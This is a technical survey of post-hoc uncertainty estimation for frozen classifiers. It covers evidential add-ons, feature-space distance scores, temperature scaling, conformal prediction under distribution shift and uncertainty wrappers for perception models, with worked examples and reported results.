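An evidential network outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single set of them. For $K$ classes this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k$ is the total evidence. More evidence concentrates the distribution around the predicted probabilities.

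With two classes, $\alpha=(1,1)$ and $\alpha=(100,100)$ both predict 50/50. With $(1,1)$, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as it would be to someone who has no idea whether "kichwa" means head or tail. With $(100,100)$, the probability is almost certainly close to 0.5, as it is for a well-tested coin. The entropy split used for ensembles also works here, with the Dirichlet distribution replacing the ensemble members. The disagreement term is 0.28 bits for $(1,1)$ and 0.004 bits for $(100,100)$. Computing these values takes one run of the network.

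Most evidential methods require the engineer to train the network this way from the start. The Dirichlet meta-model, from *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022), instead adds a small network to a frozen base model. The small network takes features from several of the base model's layers and outputs the $\alpha_k$. It trains on the base model's own training set. To decide when to stop training, the engineer adds noise to held-out images and stops when the uncertainty scores best separate the noisy images from the clean ones. The method therefore needs no extra data, but it assumes that noisy images are a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliar ones.

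On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the meta-model detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC that rounds to 1.000. The base model's entropy reached 0.864, and LULA, a Laplace-based add-on that also trains on unfamiliar images, reached 0.971. The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.944 for house numbers, but only from 0.801 to 0.821 for pictures of scenes, a difference within the variation between runs. For detecting errors on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the meta-model's best AUROC was 0.858, below the base model's 0.872. A team that only wants to reject likely mistakes on familiar images might gain nothing from the meta-model.

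Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, change only the logits. Their add-on, ETN, reads the frozen model's last hidden layer and predicts a distribution over a positive scaling factor $A$ for each input. It draws several values of $A$, computes

$$\alpha=\operatorname{softplus}(A\,z)+b,\qquad \operatorname{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^{u})$$

for each one, and averages the resulting probabilities. Here $z$ is the vector of logits and $b$ a learned starting amount of evidence. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the base model's accuracy survives. About ten draws are enough, and they are cheap because the base model runs only once.

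ETN needs little data; for CIFAR-10, Chun and colleagues fitted it on 5% of the training images, which they had held back. They measured how well confidence separated familiar images from pictures of house numbers using AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ETN scored 0.852, compared with 0.837 for a deep ensemble, 0.813 for the Dirichlet meta-model and 0.772 for Laplace. ETN's lead over the ensemble is about as large as the variation between runs.

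The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. Chun and colleagues fitted all the methods on a fifth of the validation images, and most of the methods other than ETN damaged the pretrained classifier. Accuracy was 79.6% with ETN, 27.0% for the ensemble and 2.5% for the meta-model, so the baseline results reflect how the methods perform with little data rather than when properly trained. The Laplace result for picking out correct answers, an AUPR of 0.001 at 69.8% accuracy, appears to be wrong. The lowest possible AUPR at that accuracy is about 0.48, which comes from ranking every wrong answer above every right one. Laplace was still ahead at detecting unfamiliar images by mutual information, with an AUPR of 0.841 to ETN's 0.794 on artistic renderings of ImageNet classes.

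Chun and colleagues also tested ETN on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they had fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. After training on a science set, ETN raised the AUPR from 0.898 to 0.917 for distinguishing science questions from questions on other subjects.

The Dirichlet meta-model does much worse in these tests than in its own paper, although both used the same network design and tested it with CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. A smaller training set alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Shen, Bu and colleagues still got an AUROC of 0.999 with a tenth of the data. The stopping rule might matter more, since it selects the meta-model directly for its ability to detect strange images.

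### Do evidential methods measure epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) show that for many evidential methods it does not. Their criticism also covers the loss used in the meta-model paper, which has the same first author, Maohao Shen.

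They prove that several evidential losses, published with quite different justifications, all push the network towards the same target:

$$\alpha(x)=\mathbf 1+\nu\,\eta(x).$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the vector of true class probabilities for input $x$, and $\nu$ is a number the engineer sets through the loss. The target does not depend on the number of training examples. With ten classes and $\nu=100$, the target for total evidence is 110, whether the network trains on a thousand examples or ten million.

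For example, if the data are flips of a fair coin, a perfectly trained network with $\nu=2$ outputs $(2,2)$, which gives 0.84 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.16 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With $\nu=200$, it outputs $(101,101)$, which gives 0.996 and 0.004 bits. After unlimited flips, the correct values are 1 bit and 0 bits. Both estimates depend on the engineer's choice of $\nu$, and more flips would not change them.

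When Shen, Ryu and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size, test accuracy rose while the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Bengs and colleagues had raised the same problem earlier, although Shen, Ryu and colleagues found mistakes in the earlier proofs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) makes a similar criticism by comparing the learned distribution with a reference distribution it should match.

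Evidential methods can still detect unfamiliar inputs well. If a network sets $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, the logarithm of its total evidence is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the same raw-logit score that separated the two CIFAR-100 images at the start of this report. Researchers already train networks for this task by making the score high on familiar inputs and low on others. Shen, Ryu and colleagues argue that evidential methods do essentially the same thing, with the Dirichlet distribution as a convenient layer on top. In their CIFAR-10 tests, larger values of $\nu$ always improved detection, which makes sense if $\nu$ works as a detection threshold rather than a count of evidence.

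As a remedy, the critique proposes training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and errors. However, the approach requires training several networks first, which a team with a single frozen model usually wants to avoid.

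Some later work accepts the criticism in practice. Chun and colleagues build ETN on the unified loss from the critique and assume a $\nu$ of around 10,000. Their form of the loss differs from the one in the main theorem, but its target also contains no sample size. Their tests measure only how well the scores rank inputs, so good results are consistent with the critique. An engineer can use the total evidence to decide which inputs to reject, but can't rely on it to show whether collecting more data would help.

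### Perturbing features and checking errors

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, place a small module between two layers of a frozen network. It takes the features from the earlier layer and produces an altered version, which then passes through the rest of the network. During training, the module learns to alter the features as much as it can while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. Its loss on the base model's training data is

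$$\|\hat y-\hat y'\|_1-\lambda\,\|\phi'-\phi\|_1,$$

where $\phi'$ are the altered features and $\hat y'$ the resulting prediction. For a familiar input, the module should find changes that do not affect the answer. Those changes may affect the answer for an unfamiliar input, so the epistemic score is the size of the difference between $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$. A second branch predicts the aleatoric variance from the labels, using the same kind of loss as the variance output described earlier.

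Xu and Fan tested CUPID on a network that detects glaucoma in eye photographs and another that classifies skin lesions. They then ran the glaucoma network on photographs from other collections. The table shows AUROC, with the strongest competing method in the last column.

| Task | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors, glaucoma | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
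| Errors, skin lesions | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| Unfamiliar eye photographs (PAPILA) | 0.379 | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| Unfamiliar eye photographs (ACRIMA) | 0.717 | 0.978 | 0.941 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.978 |

The best competing method was a Bayesian neural network on glaucoma errors and Monte Carlo dropout on PAPILA. One of CUPID's two scores ranked first on every task, but it was not always the same one. The aleatoric score did well on glaucoma errors but worse than chance on PAPILA, whose photographs have lower contrast and a redder tint. An engineer would need examples of the expected kind of failure to choose between the scores in advance.

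Altering the features as much as possible explains only part of CUPID's success. Without the second term of the loss, which rewards large changes, the AUROC was still 0.839 on PAPILA and barely changed on ACRIMA. The main comparison for error detection also omits the base model's softmax confidence, an important omission because Hofman and colleagues had found an ordinary network highly competitive at this task.

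Split-point analysis looks for contradictions between estimates of the base model's errors. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Post-Hoc Split-Point Self-Consistency Verification for Efficient, Unified Quantification*, start from a fact about averages. Let $a$ be the average error when the true value is above the prediction and $b$ the average error when it is below. If the prediction equals the true mean, the errors on the two sides balance, and the overall average error is

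$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that, for inputs that look alike, the true distance to an object is 13 metres a quarter of the time and 9 metres otherwise, so the mean is 10. For a prediction of 10, $a=3$ and $b=1$, and both the overall average error and the formula give 1.5. For a prediction of 9.5, $a=3.5$ and $b=0.5$. The overall average error is then 1.25 but the formula gives 0.875, and this mismatch shows that the prediction differs from the mean.

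In practice, these averages are unknown for a new input, so Zhao and Chen train a small network, attached to the frozen model, to estimate all three from the original training data. The discrepancy between these estimates is the epistemic score. When the base model predicts a quantity, separate outputs of the small network estimate how far the true value is likely to lie above or below the prediction. These outputs give an interval, which the method adjusts using the epistemic score, but the interval's coverage is not guaranteed. Zhao and Chen report that the method matches or beats several leading methods and produces uncertainty estimates comparable to an ensemble's in a single run.

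For an unfamiliar input, the three estimates are extrapolations. They may contradict each other, which would raise the score, but they can also be wrong without contradicting each other. For classification, the method sets $a = 1-p$ and $b = p$, where $p$ is the softmax probability of each class, and learns only the overall error. It therefore checks whether the class occurs as often as the softmax implies. At $p=0.5$, the check can't detect a mismatch, because the overall error is 0.5 whatever the true frequency.

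### Distance and density in feature space

A simpler approach is to record where the training examples lie in the network's feature space and measure how far a new input is from them. For each class $c$, the engineer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$, along with a covariance matrix $S$ that describes how the features vary within classes. The distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(\phi-\mu_c)^{\top}S^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c).$$

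The covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but five standard deviations in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. A density score uses the same information to estimate how common an input's features are in the training data. Neither score requires gradients or changes to the model, and fitting them takes one pass through the training set.

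The Laplace variance $v=\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$ has a similar form, but it measures distance from zero rather than from the class averages. If an unusual input activates almost none of the features, $v$ is small, while the distance to every class average can be large. The mean logit will often be small too, so the confidence may fall anyway, but $v$ alone would not show that the input is unusual.

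Gillis and Trappenberg rate several distance-aware methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than an ensemble. But these methods also shape the features during training, so the rating may not apply to an ordinary frozen network. Densities are also hard to estimate when there are many features. Shen, Ryu and colleagues found that evidential methods with a built-in density model had no clear advantage on real images, and that the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. Zhao and Chen add that feature-density scores mostly detect abrupt changes and reveal little about gradual differences among familiar inputs.

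When a model predicts quantities, distance in feature space can help estimate the size of its error. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues' add-on for physics networks fits a Gaussian process to the frozen network's errors. It treats errors at two points as related only if the points are close in physical space and have similar internal features, so neighbouring points on opposite sides of a shock wave can have very different errors. Across five physics problems, its calibration was competitive with that of deep ensembles, and it needed a fraction of the computation.

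### The limit set by frozen features

Suppose the hospital's network recognises skin lesions by their colour and outline, and its layers discard fine texture. A rare malignant lesion $x_1$ with the same colour and outline as a harmless mole $x_2$ then produces the same features, so $\phi(x_1)=\phi(x_2)$. Any function of $\phi$ gives the same value for both, so no Laplace variance, evidential head or density score computed from those features can distinguish them. More training data for the add-on would not help. The same limit applies to small networks that take a language model's internal activations as input.

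Exact matches are rare in practice, but partial ones have measurable effects. When Shen, Bu and colleagues restricted their meta-model to the last layer's features and made it linear, its AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.906 for house numbers and from 0.981 to 0.888 for a set of miniature ImageNet photographs. The simpler design may account for some of the drop, but the main reason is most likely that earlier layers keep details that the last layer has lost. An engineer with access to the model's internal layers should therefore usually include some of the earlier ones.

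An add-on that takes the raw input avoids the frozen features, but it may not use the extra information. The second network that Bramlage and Curio trained received the full photograph and was still much worse than an ensemble at detecting mirrored rooms. Its original training data contained nothing that linked mirrored rooms to larger errors.

Separately trained networks have an advantage here because each one learns its own features. Two lesions that have the same features in one network may have different features in another, so the networks' predictions can differ. Designs such as SNGP instead constrain the layers during training so that different inputs keep different features. The Gaussian process add-on for physics networks applies a similar constraint, but only to its own layers, so it cannot restore information already lost in the frozen layers.

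## Calibration and conformal prediction

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction need only the base model's outputs and a calibration set, which contains cases with known answers that weren't used in training. Temperature scaling uses the calibration set to correct the model's confidence, and conformal prediction uses it to decide how many answers to return for each input.

### Temperature scaling

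Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Temperatures above 1 lower the model's confidence, and those below 1 raise it. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, for example, the top class has a probability of 87% at $T=1$ and 67% at $T=2$. The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on the calibration set, a search that takes a fraction of a second. If only the probabilities are available, raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1 has the same effect, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

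Adjusting this one number can greatly reduce calibration error. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut a 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, matrix scaling, recombines the logits using a full matrix of weights. It raised the ECE to 0.255 because it had to fit about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues report that it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016.

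Like ETN's scaling factor, the temperature never changes the predicted class, so temperature scaling can't fix a wrong prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits always preserves the predicted class.

Temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. If the model happens to get every calibration case right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, so the fitted model becomes completely confident. Requiring $T\ge1$ prevents this, but it also stops temperature scaling from correcting an underconfident model such as ConvNeXt.

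Temperature scaling can't detect unfamiliar inputs either. In the hospital example, a temperature of 2 would lower the network's confidence in its wrong answer from 95% to 81%, which is still above the 80% threshold. A familiar, harmless mole with the same logits would also get 81%. Temperature scaling corrects average confidence over the calibration set and doesn't measure whether a particular input resembles the training data.

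Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the inputs change. Hekler and colleagues tested EVA, another recent image classifier, on increasingly corrupted photographs. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. EVA was underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. Corruption then lowered its accuracy, so its original, lower confidence would have matched its accuracy better.

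Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested classifiers built on 16 frozen networks for satellite and aerial images. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles made up for the loss of calibration under simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers remained so confident that a rule for rejecting low-confidence answers would have accepted nearly every answer. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that including out-of-distribution images when fitting the temperature can improve calibration under shift. This requires finding suitable images first.

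### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. The engineer chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set should contain the true answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

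1. Hold out $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training the base model.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration case.
4. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where
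$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$
and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, $k=20\times0.9=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.85 and 0.97. The 18th smallest is 0.85, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a network that distinguishes moles, melanomas and other lesions, three new photographs might give:

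| Mole | Melanoma | Other | Set returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Mole |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Mole, melanoma |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | All three |

A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases. With eight, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method has to return every possible answer.

The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the true answer}\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

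If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, so the sets are not much larger than the target requires.

The proof starts by ranking the new case and the 19 calibration cases together by the scores of their true answers. If the new case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. Its true answer is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it has one of the 18 lowest of the 20 scores. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

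This argument doesn't depend on the base model's accuracy. The model determines the scores, but it applies the same rule to all 20 cases, so the new one is still equally likely to have any rank. A bad model gives many true answers high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores would give the right coverage, although the sets would be useless.

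The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the 20 cases would be just as likely to occur in any other order. Independent cases from one population are exchangeable. Calibration cases that the model trained on are not exchangeable with new ones, because the model has already fitted their answers, so their scores tend to be too low. Exchangeability also usually fails if the new patients come from a different population.

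The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 19 cases, coverage on future patients could be well above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage, a Beta distribution, which implies that about one in twelve calibration sets of this size leads to coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they recommend using roughly that many.

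Conformal prediction can use the output of almost any other add-on. If a model predicts a quantity $\hat y$ and an ensemble or another method supplies an uncertainty $u(x)$, the score can be $|y-\hat y|/u(x)$. The prediction set is the interval $\hat y\pm\hat q\,u(x)$. For a predicted distance of 10 metres, an uncertainty of 0.5 metres and a threshold $\hat q$ of 2, the interval runs from 9 to 11 metres. If the uncertainty estimates are consistently half as large as they should be, the threshold doubles to compensate. If their relative error varies between inputs, average coverage is still correct, but some intervals will be too narrow and others too wide.

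### Average and group coverage

Suppose the hospital serves a main clinic and a small clinic that uses a different camera. It checks the sets for 1,000 patients:

| Clinic | Patients | Sets containing the true answer | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Small | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall coverage is exactly on target, yet the prediction sets omit the true label for most of the small clinic's patients. The conformal guarantee allows this because it applies only to coverage averaged over all patients. This can happen even without distribution shift, when the calibration set has the same mix of clinics as the patients the model is used on.

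If the hospital knows which clinic each patient comes from, it can calibrate separately for each one and get 90% coverage in both. Each clinic then needs enough calibration cases, and the small clinic's prediction sets will probably grow a lot. This works only for groups that someone has defined. Achieving 90% coverage for every individual input generally requires either strong assumptions or prediction sets too large to be useful.

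The choice of score also affects how often the sets cover different groups. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, scoring each answer as 1 minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by scoring each answer as the sum of the probabilities from the top class down to that answer. For the second photograph in the earlier example, "melanoma" would score $0.55+0.35=0.90$.

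Temperature scaling changes these sums and therefore the prediction sets. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) found that, for adaptive methods, it improved coverage within individual classes but made the sets larger. With two classes and the simpler score, temperature scaling doesn't change the sets, because it leaves all the scores in the same order.

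### How coverage fails under distribution shift

Lee (2026), *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The eight tasks were to predict details of an order, such as its payment terms or the office handling it. Lee trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on records from before February 2020. The calibration cases came from February to July 2020, and the test cases came from later records. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives averages over 50 training runs. The last column shows the share of each model's total feature importance that fell on its most important feature.

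| Task | Coverage, February–July | Coverage, later | Loss (points) | Top feature's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Trade terms (items) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
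| Trade terms (sales) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Three standard shift detectors, which compare old inputs with new ones, found a shift in all eight tasks. Their signal strength was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. The loss depends on whether the model relied on the part of the inputs that changed, which the detectors don't measure. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important feature was a document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data.

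The sets also did not grow, which would have warned users of the problem. In the worst tasks they shrank, because the models became more confident while getting more answers wrong. When Lee repeated the procedure using only pre-pandemic records, coverage fell far less, so the ordinary passage of time does not explain the larger drop.

Lee proposes the top feature's share as a warning sign that engineers can check before deployment. Its rank correlation with the coverage loss was 0.83 on these tasks and 0.85 after adding eight tasks from other fields. It would still have given a false alarm for the sales-office model, which lost almost no coverage even though its top feature had a 43% share. For neural networks the correlation was only 0.43, so the measure offers little help with an image classifier.

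Moving a model to another hospital can do as much damage. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India. Against a target of 0.90, conformal coverage was between 0.80 and 0.98 on held-out patients from that hospital, but between 0.21 and 0.25 on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The calibration error (ECE) also rose, from at most 0.022 in India, mostly after recalibration, to at least 0.68 in Boston.

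In India 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston, and seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston records. Eniolade filled these in with typical values from India. The classifiers then ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance. Logistic regression returned exactly one answer for every patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same score it would get by diagnosing everyone with the disease.

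Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test, and the drop might be much smaller at a hospital with complete records. But all five classifiers had separated sick from healthy patients perfectly in India, so the experiment still shows how poorly the result at the first hospital predicts the result at the second.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If some kinds of input have become more common, the engineer can give similar calibration cases more weight when computing the threshold. The weight is

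$$w(x)=\frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the new population}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the old one}}.$$

Suppose the small clinic accounts for 10% of the calibration cases but 50% of future patients. Each of its cases then gets a weight of 5, and each case from the main clinic gets 0.56. The threshold moves towards the small clinic's scores, so the sets grow if its patients are harder to classify. Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new population but no new labels.

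*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The relation between inputs and answers must stay the same, and the old data must include every kind of input found in the new population. If the small clinic's camera is new, no old photographs resemble its pictures, so reweighting cannot help. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which makes the threshold less stable. In the clinic example, a standard formula shows that 1,000 weighted calibration cases are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

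When the frequency of each answer changes, as with the lower rate of kidney disease in Boston, the weights must be based on the answers instead. This method assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places. The missing measurements broke that assumption in Eniolade's experiment, so reweighting would probably not have been enough.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

When true answers arrive soon after the predictions, the system can adjust the threshold as it goes. In adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès that Lee tested, the allowed error rate changes after each case:

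$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With a 90% target and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the allowed error rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001. The changes cancel out at nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage.

This method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but it controls only the average coverage over a long run of cases. Coverage can be poor just after a sudden change and can remain poor in a minority group. The method also needs feedback that many systems lack. A hospital that biopsies only suspicious lesions will not find out promptly whether its prediction sets for the other lesions were right.

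In the supply-chain study, adaptive thresholds raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points in the three worst tasks. But for sales group, the sets grew to 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, or at least 340 answers per order. Lee judged only the shipping-condition sets still usable, which contained about 30% of 45 possible answers. Retraining every three months was not an adequate substitute for adaptive thresholds, as it raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition but only 2 points for sales group.

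### Pseudo-calibration

Pseudo-calibration is used when the new population has no labels. The simplest version runs the base model on new inputs, treats its predictions as the true answers and computes a threshold from them. This hides the model's mistakes and makes the threshold too low, because the model's own prediction always fits best by the model's own score.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) prove that coverage with this simple version is at least the target minus the classifier's loss on the new inputs. That loss is at least the error rate, so with an 80% target and a classifier that is wrong on 30% of the new inputs, the guaranteed coverage is at most 50%. With their score, each set also contains at most one answer, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

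The improved version keeps the predicted label where the classifier is confident and substitutes a random class where the classifier is uncertain. Random labels usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold. Labelled data from the old population determine how uncertain the classifier must be before the method switches to random labels. The analysis assumes that each class stays equally common and that the inputs within a class move only a limited distance.

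They tested the methods with an 80% coverage target on images altered by noise and changes in appearance. Each cell below gives the coverage and then the average number of answers per set. The last column uses true labels from the altered images, which would not be available in practice.

| Images and shift strength | Old threshold | Predicted labels | Partly random labels | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
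| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% / 0.86 | 49.5% / 0.80 | 90.9% / 3.84 | 79.8% / 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% / 0.83 | 29.1% / 0.79 | 78.4% / 4.84 | 80.0% / 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% / 4.52 | 42.0% / 0.80 | 93.1% / 15.23 | 79.6% / 5.76 |
| Digits, 2.0 | 23.9% / 0.41 | 33.4% / 0.80 | 52.5% / 2.27 | 80.3% / 5.52 |

Average set sizes below 1 mean that some sets were empty. The partly random labels helped in every row. However, they overshot on CIFAR-100, where the sets were more than twice as large as necessary, and fell far short on the digits. Without labels from the new population, an engineer could not tell whether they had overshot or fallen short.

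### Audited conformal prediction

Calibrating ordinary split conformal prediction on a small labelled sample from the new population restores the right average coverage, but coverage may still be too low on the inputs that the shift has made hardest. To address this, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the base model's answer is correct, and the rest to set the threshold.

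With two classes, the audit model's estimate replaces the base model's confidence. If the base model answers "benign" with 95% confidence but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that this is right, the probabilities become 60% benign and 40% malignant. The prediction set is then more likely to include both classes. Another version sorts inputs into groups by their audit estimates and is meant to reach the target coverage in each group. Its guarantee weakens if the audit model puts many inputs in the wrong group.

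Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, 90% of them from the hospital where the base model was trained and 10% from another. They used 200 to 2,000 labelled images from this mixture. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the images on which the base model was unreliable. Temperature scaling did not fix this, and retraining the base model on the new sample produced overly large sets. Audited sets gave better coverage on the images where the base model was unreliable and were close in size to the ordinary sets.

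The method makes no assumption about how the population changed, but its guarantee applies only to the population the labels came from, so another shift would require a new labeled sample. The audit model may also be poor when labels are scarce, especially since some of them must be set aside for calibration.

A correct threshold also can't make up for information the base model lacks. In Boston, answering "no disease" for everyone would be right for 76% of the patients. If a classifier has no information about which patients are sick and always returns at least one answer, it must return both "disease" and "no disease" for at least 58% of them to reach 90% coverage.

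## Judging a perception model from outside

A car that reads traffic signs with a camera usually has other sensors too, such as a rain sensor or a GPS receiver. These supply information that the sign-reading network never gets, which can help predict when the network will be wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) describes an add-on, the uncertainty wrapper, that uses such information. For each answer, the wrapper returns an upper bound on the chance that the answer is wrong. It treats the base model as a black box and does not need its softmax confidence.

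### Three sources of error

The wrapper handles three sources of error separately:

| Source | Traffic-sign example | Part of the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fit | The network confuses two speed limits in a clear image | Error rate on labelled test cases |
| Input quality | Rain or a dirty lens obscures the sign | A quality model measures the conditions, and a decision tree converts them into an error bound |
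| Use outside the intended scope | The car drives into another country | A scope model measures facts such as position, and a second model estimates the chance that the car is out of scope |

A network can also fall outside its intended scope while still being used in the same country, because traffic signs change. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 of them in 2017.

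Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example in which the network reports a 50 km/h limit in three situations. In Mannheim in dry weather, the wrapper puts the chance of error below 0.2%. With 7 millimetres of rain an hour, the bound rises to 1.7%. In New York the bound is 100%, so the wrapper gives no assurance.

The 100% is a deliberate worst case. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, argue that nobody can test a model representatively on the endless variety of inputs outside its scope, so engineers should count every such use as a failure. If $u$ is the error bound inside the scope and $q$ the chance of being outside it, the total chance of error is at most

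$$u(1-q)+q.$$

With $u=1\%$ and $q=5\%$, the total is 5.95%. Improving the network lowers only $u$, so the total can't fall below 5% unless the scope check also improves.

### From a decision tree to an error bound

Engineers build the part that handles input quality in five steps:

1. List the quality factors that might affect the network, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each one. A rain sensor would do for rain, as would a second network trained to detect it.
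2. Run the base model on labelled images, and record the factors and whether each answer was right.
3. Fit a decision tree to these records. At each branch, the fitting algorithm picks the factor and threshold that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Each leaf, or endpoint, then groups situations with similar error rates, such as heavy rain at night.
4. Run a separate set of labelled images through the base model and the tree, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence.
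5. In use, measure the current conditions, find the matching leaf and return its bound.

Step 4 needs new images because the tree has already fitted the first set. Conformal prediction needs new data for the same reason. The first set can contain many examples of rare defects so that the tree learns their effects, but the second must reflect how often those defects occur in real use.

Suppose a leaf contains $n$ calibration cases and the network got all of them right. If its true error rate were $u$, the probability of such a perfect record would be $(1-u)^n$. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is the value of $u$ that makes this probability 0.1%:

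$$u=1-0.001^{1/n}.$$

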